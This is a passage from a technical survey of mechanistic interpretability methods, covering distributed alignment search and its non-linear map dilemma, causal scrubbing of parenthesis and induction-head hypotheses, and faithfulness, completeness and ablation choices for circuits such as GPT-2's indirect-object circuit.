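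DAS consistently scored best in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for finding variables in language models. This isn't surprising, since it was the only method trained on the high-level model's answers. Sparse autoencoder features did worse than individual neurons. For the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, the best-layer scores in Gemma-2-2B were 93% for DAS, 84% for a learned choice of neurons, 65% for autoencoder features and 33% for random directions. The carried digit in two-digit addition was much harder to find. In the same model, DAS scored 35% on it and random directions scored 26%.

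Some recent methods reduce what the researcher has to supply:

- Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, replace the executable high-level model with a list of possible answers and a rule for which one a swap should produce. The network's own probabilities on the source prompt serve as the training target. With equal data and training, the method performs about as well as DAS. On science questions that Gemma-2-2B got wrong, the learned swap carried over the model's own wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 72% for a swap trained on correct answers.
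- Chang and colleagues record how swaps of each high-level variable change the output, do the same for each candidate site, and match the two sets of records without any gradient descent. Using the matches to decide where to run DAS made the search about 3.6 times faster on binary addition and 20 times faster on multiple-choice questions, with similar accuracy.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on the same benchmark, in which the entries that improved most on finding variables used non-linear maps. Whether those gains reflect better explanations depends on what a non-linear map can do by itself.

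### The non-linear representation dilemma

DAS only rotates the state before swapping, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require a rotation. Any invertible function $\phi$ would do: apply $\phi$ to both states, swap some coordinates, apply $\phi^{-1}$, and let the network continue. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on $\phi$, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. They need five assumptions:

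- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same state at any layer.
- At every layer, for each possible output, some state leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network answers every input correctly.

The proof uses $\phi$ as a lookup table, so the map performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network. Every input produces a distinct state, so $\phi$ can identify the input, write the value of the algorithm's variable into one coordinate, and keep the rest of the information in the spare ones. A swap then creates a combination of coordinates that may not correspond to any input. $\phi^{-1}$ can map this combination to a state that leads to the output the algorithm predicts, and the third assumption ensures that such a state exists.

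The theorem shows that such a map exists but does not show that it can be found. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of different complexity, using invertible neural networks for the non-linear ones. On the task with two pairs of objects, linear maps had lower IIA at the third layer than at earlier layers, which would normally suggest that the variables are no longer available there. The drop disappeared with a non-linear map. The most complex map reached more than 80% IIA on a network with random, untrained weights.

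They also tested Pythia language models on sentences like the earlier one about John, Mary and the bottle of milk. The algorithm has one variable, for whether the giver is the first or the second person named. A non-linear map reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size from 31 to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to solve the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA at every stage of its training. The IIA of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's ability.

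Untrained models violate the theorem's fifth assumption, so the experiments cover a case that the proof does not. The experiments also show limits on what a learned map can do. IIA was low when the test sentences used names absent from training. For a third object-task algorithm, which stores the first object itself, IIA stayed near 50% with every map tested.

Linear maps may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, while non-linear maps can succeed even when the network does not contain the variable. No principle determines how complex a map should be. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to think the network stores the variable linearly.

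Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem. They compare it with arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements any computation. They argue that a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of allowed maps. If the class has no limits, the claim may be true but explains little, because a good explanation also predicts what the network will do on new inputs. A map is more likely to support such predictions if it picks out something the network's later layers can use, which is an argument for linear maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard don't treat linearity as a law, since small recurrent networks can store sequences non-linearly, but they knew of no causal variable stored that way in a pretrained large language model.

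The failure on new names supports their emphasis on generalization. It also suggests testing a map on inputs that differ in kind from those it was trained on, and fitting the same type of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the map fitted to the untrained copy scores as high, the original score is not evidence about what the network learned.

### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

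A linear map can also contribute to the result itself. Wu and colleagues and Sutter and colleagues found that the IIA of DAS sometimes exceeded the network's ordinary accuracy. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied a related puzzle by comparing DAS with whole-state patching, which copies the entire source state at the same site without any learning.

Swapping a learned part of a state can score higher than swapping the whole state, even though the whole state contains that part. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammar tasks, the published DAS score is a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times the score of whole-state patching, depending on model size. A single learned direction for sentiment in Pythia-1.4B has a published score of 109.8%, on a scale where copying the whole state scores 100%.

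Let $z$ be the logit of the source's answer minus the logit of the base's answer, and let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$. For a small change $v$ in the state, $z$ changes by about $w \cdot v$, where the gradient $w$ gives the sensitivity of $z$ to each neuron. Copying the whole state therefore changes $z$ by $w \cdot \Delta$, and swapping along one direction $d$ changes it by $(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$. For a complete set of perpendicular directions $d_1, \dots, d_D$,

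$$w \cdot \Delta = \sum_{j=1}^{D} (w \cdot d_j)(d_j \cdot \Delta)$$

The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the effects of the others add up to a negative number. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's two-neuron example, the source and base differ only in the first neuron, $\Delta = (1, 0)$, but the output is equally sensitive to both neurons, $w = (1, 1)$.

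| What the experimenter swaps | Change in the state | Change in $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction (0.92, 0.38) | (0.85, 0.35) | 1.21 |
| Direction (−0.38, 0.92) | (0.15, −0.35) | −0.21 |

The second neuron has the same value in both runs, but swapping along (0.92, 0.38) still raises it, which changes the output. The inputs actually differ along (1, 0), and swapping along that direction gives exactly 1, so the less accurate direction has the larger effect. If the output ignored the first neuron, with $w = (0, 1)$, copying the whole state would do nothing, but swapping along a direction halfway between the two neurons would still change $z$ by 0.5. This is an example of the "subspace illusion", in which an edit works through a normally dormant pathway.

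The average effect of swapping along $d$, over many pairs, is $d^\top M d$, where $M = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[w\Delta^\top + \Delta w^\top]$. It can take any value between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $M$, and the sum of all the eigenvalues is the average effect of copying the whole state. The network and the inputs fix this range, and the training objective determines where in it the learned direction ends up. Cross-entropy pushes the effect toward the top of the range because its loss keeps falling as the source's answer becomes more probable, even after $z$ has passed the value it has when the network runs on the source.

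If the output is sensitive to the same direction on every pair, the largest possible effect depends only on the angle $\theta$ between that direction and the average change in the state:

$$\frac{\text{largest effect of one direction}}{\text{effect of the whole state}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

For tasks with two possible answers, the median angle at the last state before the output was 79.7°, which gives a ratio of about 3.3.

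### Changing only the objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this account on 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They first looked at the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same total effect, $T$, as replacing the input. The effect of DAS with cross-entropy exceeded $T$ in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and its median was between 1.6 and 3.0 times $T$, depending on the model. When they instead trained from the same starting directions to minimize the squared difference between each pair's effect and its $T$, the learned effects differed from $T$ by a median of 3%.

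The excess remains on new test pairs, because the extra push on the output works for them too. But the excess often disappeared when the test sentences had a different construction from the training sentences.

Earlier in the network, one site usually carries only part of the total effect, $T$, so the reference is the effect of copying the whole state at that site, $G$. Across six smaller models, DAS with cross-entropy produced an effect larger than $G$ at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. Squared-error loss with $T$ as the target also overshot $G$, by a median of 0.09 $T$, nearly as much as cross-entropy's 0.11 $T$. With $G$ as the target, the effect ended up close to $G$, so the target has to be the effect through that site rather than the total effect.

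Much of the excess inside the network comes from changes in attention. Holding the later attention weights at their base values removed 58% of the excess, but only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching. The learned edits often made later positions attend more to the edited position.

CausalGym's released code passed the base and source positions in swapped order, which mattered for 19 of the 29 tasks. After correcting this, Tanyel and Ayvaz still found that DAS scored higher than whole-state patching on all 19, at each of the five model sizes they reran. The sentiment result is less certain. Their rerun of that experiment gave 114.7%, with a 95% interval from 85% to 137%, so the original 109.8% may not reflect a true value above 100%.

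IIA can hide the problem because it measures only whether the answer changed as predicted. If patching the whole state gets every pair right, patching a direction that moves the output three times as far gets the same score.

### Reporting the whole state's effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting whole-state patching beside every learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of copying the whole state at the same site, with a confidence interval. Inside the network, also measure what the site adds when the experimenter copies one other region of the same layer, and use the larger figure.
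2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the learned direction, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If the reference is indistinguishable from zero, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the learned edit with attention held fixed. The whole check takes at most five edited runs per test pair and needs no gradients. The examples below come from Qwen2.5-0.5B, with effects given as multiples of $T$. The first four are from a movie review and the last is from another sentence.

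| Site | Learned effect | Whole-state reference | Ratio | Learned effect, attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | – | 0.43 |

"Cherished" at layer 10 has a larger learned effect than "sweet" at layer 8, but the whole-state reference reverses their order of importance. A ratio below 1, as for "sweet" at layer 2, isn't evidence against a direction, because the site may produce some of its effect only together with another region.

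The comparison works when the predicted answer is the source's own answer. In the addition example, swapping the stored sum should give 12, but copying a whole layer from the source gives the source's answer, 15. Swapping the correct part should score higher here than swapping the whole state, so a ratio above 1 does not indicate an inflated effect. The additive decomposition also covers only perpendicular linear parts. For the non-linear maps in the shared task, whole-state patching can still show how much of a higher score goes beyond what the network produces at the site, but the effects of the parts need not add up to the effect of patching the whole state.

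## Resampling everything a hypothesis calls irrelevant

An interchange intervention can show that one part of a network's state stores a variable, but it doesn't test the claim that the rest of the network is irrelevant. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes a way to test both claims together by replacing as many activations as the hypothesis allows with activations from other inputs that should work equally well. If the hypothesis is correct, the network's average performance shouldn't change.

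### The three components of a hypothesis

The thing to explain is an average over a dataset, usually the network's average loss. A hypothesis about it consists of:

- **A graph of the network, $G$.** Its nodes are steps of the computation, and its edges show which steps feed into which. The researcher may rewrite the computation in any way that gives the same result on every input in the dataset.
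- **An interpretation graph, $I$.** Its nodes are understandable steps, such as "is the first number above 3?"
- **A correspondence, $c$.** This gives each node of $I$ its own node in $G$, and each edge of $I$ must have a matching edge in $G$. Any node of $G$ without a partner counts as unimportant.

The correspondence only matches nodes. Unlike an alignment map, it includes no function that converts an activation into a value.

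Because $G$ can be rewritten, researchers can test a proposed formula $f(x)$ for a component's output. They write the output as $f(x)$ plus a remainder and treat the remainder as unimportant. In the earlier four-number example, adding back the remainder restored the original activation for any list of parts. Here the remainder comes from a different input, so a poor formula distorts the rebuilt activation.

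### The algorithm on a toy case

In Redwood's toy case, each input has three numbers and a true/false label. Nodes A and B read the numbers, and node D combines the outputs of A, B and another node, C. Under the hypothesis, A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, and D is true if either check succeeds. C and the third number are hypothesized to be unimportant.

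This hypothesis allows two kinds of replacement:

- **Equivalent activations.** The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number above 3, so A's activation on one can replace its activation on the other.
- **Unimportant inputs.** The second and third numbers that A reads can come from any input, and so can the first and third numbers that B reads and everything that C reads.

The algorithm starts at the output and works backward. Suppose the original input is (5, 6, 7):

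1. D should be true. Pick a random input for which D should also be true, say (8, 0, 4).
2. On (8, 0, 4), A should be true and B should be false. Pick a separate random input that matches each of these, say (5, 1, 9) for A and (2, 3, 6) for B. For C, pick any input, say (1, 9, 2).
3. Only the first number should matter to A, so keep the 5 and take the other numbers from a random input. A might then run on (5, 2, 0). In the same way, keep the 3 for B, which might run on (9, 3, 4).
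4. Compute D from these three activations, and score the output against the label of (5, 6, 7).

B was true on the original input and is now false, but D should still be true because A is. Repeating the procedure over many random choices gives the scrubbed average, which should be close to the ordinary one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{scrubbed}}(G, I, c) \approx \mathbb{E}_{x}[f(x)]$$

where $f(x)$ is now the measured behavior on input $x$, such as the loss.

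A and B receive the same three numbers in an ordinary run, but in the scrubbed run A received 5 as the first number and B received 9. To allow this, the algorithm unfolds the graph into a tree, in which every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. It then replaces an activation by changing the inputs to that activation's branch. A step that feeds several later steps appears once for each of them, so the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation graph.

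By convention, all the unimportant inputs to a given node come from the same random input. Otherwise the result would depend on whether the researcher had drawn an attention layer as one node or as a separate node for each head.

### Why resample

Redwood argues for resampling by defining an irrelevant component as one where later layers may rely on the usual range of its outputs but not on which output goes with which input. Requiring later layers to ignore the component completely would be too strict, because replacing its output with huge numbers would break almost any network. Resampling tests exactly the looser definition, since it keeps the usual distribution of outputs and removes their connection to the current input.

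Zero and mean ablation replace a component's output with a constant, so they also remove its normal variation. Suppose a component outputs +1 or −1 equally often. Its mean is 0, a value it never produces. If the network was trained with dropout, which randomly disables components, a later layer may have learned to use a backup when it receives a 0. Mean ablation would then do little harm, and the component would look unimportant. Resampling would supply the wrong sign half the time and show that the network does use the component.

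Replacing an activation with a constant can also bias the score. If the constant happens to raise the network's numerical predictions, it improves performance on data where they were too low and harms performance where they were too high.

Resampling many components at once has a similar problem. Each activation is normal by itself, but there may be no single input that produces them all. Even so, causal scrubbing made resampling a common alternative to mean ablation, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes.

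### Checking a parenthesis classifier

Redwood applied the method to a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Earlier work had suggested an algorithm that goes through the string from right to left, tracks the nesting depth, and answers "balanced" if the depth ends at zero and never becomes negative. Two attention heads seemed to check whether the string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and a third seemed to check the depth.

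The score for each hypothesis is the share of loss recovered. The intact model's loss, 0.0003, counts as 100%, and the loss with randomly shuffled labels, 4.30, counts as 0%.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads check for equal numbers, one checks depth | 0.52 | 88% |
| The two heads also check that the first parenthesis is open | 0.30 | 93% |
| As above, plus how these two heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% |
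| Second row, plus how the depth head gets its information | 0.68 | 84% |
| All of these claims together | 1.22 | 72% |

The second row adds a check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis. Without it, the first hypothesis treats ")(()" only as a string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so the algorithm can insert the two heads' activations from this string into a run on a balanced one. But the heads had already detected that the string was unbalanced. Adding the check cut the loss on balanced strings from 1.31 to 0.65. The researchers knew about this check from their earlier work and noted that a score of 88% alone would not have revealed that it was missing.

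The depth head was harder to explain. When the researchers resampled its input separately at each position, they recovered only 77%. The head classifies a string as unbalanced if any one position fails, so a single bad replacement among up to 40 can change the answer. They traced part of the problem to a first-layer head that computes the proportion of open parentheses from each position onward. They had assumed that this head ignored earlier positions, but it gives them some weight. When they corrected their formula to account for this, they recovered 84%.

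The score also rose from 77% to 84% when the researchers kept the old formula and added claims about which components supply the information at each position. These claims allow more replacements, which should normally lower the score. Here, the score rose because drawing the components from separate inputs diluted some of the misleading signals. The researchers concluded that the improvement wasn't evidence for the added claims.

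The percentages also make the results look better than they are, because the baseline is so bad. About 26% of the strings are balanced. A model that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of about 0.57, which counts as 87% recovered. The complete hypothesis does worse than that. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the classifier is very confident, so each wrong answer adds a lot to the loss. The scrubbed model does better on accuracy, with 82% correct, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

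### Five revisions of the induction hypothesis

Induction is a way of predicting repeated text. If "Dursley" appeared earlier as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", a model that reaches "urs" again can predict "ley". *Causal Scrubbing Results on Induction Heads* tests how two heads do this in a language model with two attention layers and no MLP layers.

An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at every available position. It attends to the positions whose keys match the query and copies information, called values, from them. In the standard account, a first-layer head marks each position with the preceding token, so the position of "ley" carries the mark "urs". At the second "urs", the induction head's query matches that mark, so the head attends to "ley" and copies it. Queries and values should therefore depend only on the tokens at their own positions, and keys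 should depend only on the first-layer head.

The researchers tested this on text positions ending in a token for which induction tends to help. The model's loss there was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when they replaced the induction heads' outputs with those from another text. The scores below are shares of this 0.053 difference. The researchers scrubbed queries, keys and values separately first, then all together.

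| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. All first-layer heads contribute, but variation in their attention doesn't matter | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Four first-layer heads run without scrubbing | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. For queries, three of these heads act as if they attend only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
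| 5. The fourth head also behaves differently around certain tokens | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The standard account therefore explains these heads poorly, even though each of its three claims recovers at least half of the difference by itself. The first revision helped because many heads attend partly to the current token, and later heads can learn to use the result. The second allows for matches on several tokens in a row, which are stronger evidence of a repeat than a match on one token.

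The researchers traced the remaining failure to some first-layer heads that attend to other copies of the current token. From one occurrence of "Democratic", for example, a head attended to all the earlier ones. Repeated tokens appear in different places in each text, so attention weights taken from another text pointed to unrelated words. But first-layer heads take only the tokens themselves as input, so copying from an earlier "Democratic" gives the same result as copying from the current one. In the fourth revision, the researchers treated these heads as attending only to the current token and resampled the difference. This lost almost nothing in the queries.

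The final revision accounts for places where the head that usually attends to the preceding token behaves differently: after "a", "an" and certain quotation marks, and at "to" and full stops. The researchers sorted positions into typical and atypical groups and swapped attention only within each group. They called this division clearly incomplete, since the atypical cases also differ from one another.

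The third revision has the highest score but is the least informative about how the model works, because it leaves four heads unexplained. At the extreme, a hypothesis that everything matters allows no replacements and always recovers 100%. The researchers preferred the fourth and fifth revisions because they were more specific, but they had no numerical measure of specificity to weigh against the score.

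### False hypotheses that pass

Causal scrubbing tests which inputs a hypothesis treats as equivalent, not what value each activation represents. Relabeling A in the toy case from "the first number is above 3" to "the first number is 3 or less" produces the same two groups of inputs, so the replacements and the score don't change. Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset.

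The requirement for exact equivalence also limits which hypotheses the method can test. If a component represents a continuous quantity, the dataset may contain no two inputs with exactly the same value, and the algorithm won't swap inputs whose values are only close. Redwood experimented with a version that assigns probabilities to swaps but left several conceptual problems unsolved.

Averaging creates a different weakness, because a replacement can help on some inputs as much as it hurts on others. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives an example in which a program should add several digits and a last number that is either +1 or −1. The program adds them all but then adds 2 by mistake, so its error is always 2. One false hypothesis is that the program ignores the last number.

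| Last number in original input | Last number after resampling | Error |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average error is still 2 and the false hypothesis recovers 100%. Comparing the error on each input before and after scrubbing would expose the problem, since the error changes by 2 half the time. One of Redwood's researchers replied that this comparison would also penalize a hypothesis for leaving out random noise, which may have nothing to do with why the network performs well. Reporting both scores is therefore better, since a large difference between them shows that errors are canceling.

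Noise can cancel even without such an arrangement. If a network adds the same error $e$, with variance $\sigma^2$, in two places, the total is $2e$, which has variance $4\sigma^2$. Drawing the two errors from separate inputs reduces the variance to $2\sigma^2$. The scrubbed network then does better than it should, which can hide a gap elsewhere in the explanation.

A hypothesis can add information that the network lacks. Suppose a model is asked for a bit it can't compute. In easy rounds, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the model guesses. In hard rounds, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20, so it answers "I don't know" for 0 points. Under the false hypothesis that the model knows the answer in hard rounds, the algorithm can insert into a hard round the output from an easy round in which the model happened to guess the required bit. This happens half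 the time, which raises the average score in hard rounds from 0 to 5.

Redwood suggested letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis and checking whether the score changes. In the addition example, the adversary could add the last number, which would prevent the canceling swaps. The procedure doesn't yet work in general, because two hypotheses may rewrite the network in incompatible ways, and Redwood didn't know how to combine them.

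### Differences from causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should preserve the result under the hypothesis, while interchange interventions also include swaps that should change it. A hypothesis can therefore pass either test and fail the other.

One false interpretation of a simpler version of the toy network, without C, is that A and B both store the entire input and D computes the answer from A alone. If no two inputs in the dataset are the same, the algorithm can replace each activation only with itself, so this interpretation always passes. An interchange intervention can show that it is false. Under this interpretation, replacing A's activation on the base input (1, 1, 0) with its activation on the source input (1, 5, 0) should change the answer to "true", because A would then store the 5. In the real network, A is false on both inputs, so the answer stays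 "false".

The reverse can happen when experimenters swap only one variable at a time. Suppose a network has five copies of a component that checks whether a number is between 5 and 10, and it outputs the majority answer. A false interpretation labels two copies "at least 5", two "at most 10" and one "between 5 and 10", and requires at least four of these five conditions to be true. Swapping any single copy changes neither the network's output nor the interpretation's, so the false interpretation passes every such test.

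Causal scrubbing rejects this interpretation. If the inputs 1, 7 and 18 are equally frequent, the intact network outputs "true" 33% of the time. On input 7, scrubbing can take the first two copies' activations from input 18 and the next two copies' from input 1, and most copies may then be false. Scrubbing lowers that share to 23%. Interchange interventions on several variables at once would reveal the same error.

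Unfolding the graph into a tree adds some tests that ordinary swaps can't reproduce, even when several variables are swapped at once. Suppose step B reads the input, step C reads the input and B, and the output reads B and C. In the ordinary graph, swapping B affects both C and the output, and swapping C replaces everything C has computed, so the output never depends on more than two inputs. In the tree, C and the output have separate copies of B, so the output can depend on three inputs. A network that fails only on such three-way mixtures would pass every ordinary swap but fail the scrub. It isn't obvious that this should count against the hypothesis, since no real input produces the mixture.

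### Use since 2022

Barez and colleagues list causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to check circuits. But Buck Shlegeris, who helped create causal scrubbing, wrote in comments on the original post that few researchers had built on it because it is somewhat annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad. He thought the explanations really were bad, and the results helped convince Redwood to stop working on interpretability. Another commenter pointed to successful uses on small models, including one in which an explanation of modular arithmetic held up well.

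The creators also became less sure what the scores meant. A few months after publication, one wrote that he no longer knew how to interpret a score such as 20% or 50%. He proposed using the score to search for explanations, then judging those explanations by whether they helped with another task, such as finding inputs that make the model fail.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) provides an example of such a test, although the researchers checked their circuits with mean ablation instead of scrubbing. They studied a small model trained on Python code that has to close a list with one bracket or two. Their circuit measures nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens, so a longer list should dilute the signal and make the model treat a nested list as flat. The complete model did fail on longer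 lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

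## Keeping a circuit and replacing the rest

Causal scrubbing makes replacements inside a proposed mechanism as well as outside it, but a simpler and more common test replaces only what is outside. A circuit is a subset of a network's components, or of the connections between them, that a researcher proposes as the mechanism of a behavior. The components are usually attention heads and MLP layers, though some researchers build circuits from sparse autoencoder latents. To test whether a circuit is sufficient, the researcher computes its components as usual, ablates all the others, and compares the final output with the intact network's.

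*MIB* scores the result with normalized faithfulness:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the average logit difference, $N$ is the intact network, and $\varnothing$ is the "empty circuit", in which the experimenter has replaced every component. If the logit difference is 4 for the network, 1 for the empty circuit and 3.4 for the circuit, then $f = 2.4/3 = 0.8$. Dividing 3.4 by 4 would give 0.85, but that would include the logit difference of 1 that the empty circuit also produces.

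A score above 1 means the circuit favors the right answer more strongly than the network does. That is good if the aim is to find components that help with the task, but bad if the aim is to describe the network. *MIB* therefore reports both the area under $f$ and the area between $f$ and 1, each computed over a range of circuit sizes.

### The indirect-object circuit

In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the earlier one, in which John and Mary go to the store and John gives a bottle of milk to Mary. A short algorithm solves this task, called indirect object identification, by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the other.

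They worked backward from the output with path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes to later components. This led them to 26 attention heads, each at a particular token position:

| Heads | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", detect that the name has occurred before |
| Previous token and induction | 2 and 4 | Detect the same repetition by the induction mechanism |
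| S-inhibition ("S" for subject) | 4 | At the end of the sentence, reduce later heads' attention to "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name when an experimenter disables the name movers |

Wang and colleagues computed the replacements by averaging each head's output over sentences with the same template but three different names. The average keeps the grammar, including the fact that a name should come next, but removes the names themselves and the fact that one is repeated. They also tried using zeros as replacements, which gave noisy results.

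The intact model's average logit difference was 3.56, and it scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the model's, so the researchers reported that it achieved 87% of the model's performance. The test left every MLP layer running, so it doesn't show that the circuit's 26 heads can do the task alone. When the researchers knocked out all the MLP layers after the first, the model failed at the task.

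### Completeness and minimality

Disabling all the name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. A circuit without the backup heads could therefore be faithful and still omit part of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues added two criteria to detect such omissions. Let $F$ be the average logit difference, $M$ the model and $C$ the circuit.

A circuit is complete if it continues to match the model after the experimenter removes the same components from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, this score should be small:

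$$\text{incompleteness} = |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

Suppose a model has two identical pathways, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and either one alone gives a logit difference of 4. A circuit consisting only of $C_1$ is perfectly faithful. But if the experimenter removes $C_1$ from both the circuit and the model, the circuit is empty and scores 0, while the model still scores 4 through $C_2$.

A circuit is minimal if every component $v$ matters in at least one situation, which means that for some set $K$ of other components this score is large:

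$$\text{minimality} = |F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

The set $K$ is necessary because pathways can be redundant. If a circuit contains both $C_1$ and $C_2$, removing one component of $C_1$ changes nothing unless the experimenter has also removed $C_2$.

Every head in the indirect-object circuit passed the minimality test, although some changed the logit difference by only about 1%. Completeness is harder to check because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) calls the check computationally intractable. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets that a search algorithm chose to give the worst possible score. The circuit did well on the first two, but the search found subsets with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Most of these subsets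 mixed heads from several classes in no obvious pattern.

They also tested a smaller circuit that omits the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference was only 0.1 away from the model's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. Faithfulness alone would therefore have favored the smaller circuit, but removing random subsets or classes of heads easily showed that it was incomplete.

### How the replacement changes the score

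Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then varied the procedure for the indirect-object circuit:

- Replacing individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. With replacements only at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%, although this version best matches the original hypothesis.
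- Taking the replacements from a single three-name sentence instead of an average lowered the score.
- Replacing at every token position also lowered it.
- Averaging over a larger set of three-name sentences raised it.

The percentage a circuit recovers also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so averaging first gives 100% recovery. Computing the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gives the lower figure for their circuit too.

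The scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of replacement partly defines the task. Their example is a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes what proportion of the tokens so far are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Resampling leaves this information intact, so the circuit doesn't need the connection, but it does under zeroing, which destroys the information. Earlier researchers had used the circuit defined by zeroing as the ground truth for search algorithms based on resampling, so the algorithms appeared to make mistakes.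 When Miller and colleagues used the circuit defined by resampling instead, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly. For the indirect-object task, replacing activations with zeros tests for a circuit that includes the decision to output a name, while replacing them with averages tests for one that chooses between names after that decision.

**Learned constants.** Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that a replacement can do damage in two ways. It deletes information about the input, which is what the experimenter wants to measure, but it can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

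$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M_a(x), M(x))\big]$$

$M_a(x)$ is the model's output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far this output is from the normal output. No replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower loss than the best constant. The loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from different constants, and the best constant's loss is no higher than that average.

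For the median component on the indirect-object task, the learned constant did 11% as much damage as zeroing, 33% as much as averaging and 18% as much as resampling. Among circuits of 1,000 connections, the best one under learned constants had a loss 62% lower than under averages, 88% lower than under resampling and 32% lower than with values from a matched sentence with different names.

Li and Janson see another advantage in how the method scores the manual circuit. Under the older methods, a search algorithm could find smaller circuits with a loss about 85% lower than the manual circuit's. Under learned constants, the best circuit of equal size was only 29% better, which suggests that spoofing had made the manual circuit look worse than it was. The gap may also have narrowed because a constant fitted to a particular circuit can shift that circuit's output in a helpful direction, even though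 it can't carry information about the input.

The replacement can also change which of two circuits looks better. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size. It called a circuit better if, under resampling, it more often gave the model's own answer on new prompts (or, for one task, a valid answer). The worse circuit scored better on KL divergence, under the same kind of resampling, in 13–24% of pairs, depending on the algorithm that found the circuits. In those pairs, the worse circuit gave such answers less often by an average of only 1 to 2 percentage points.

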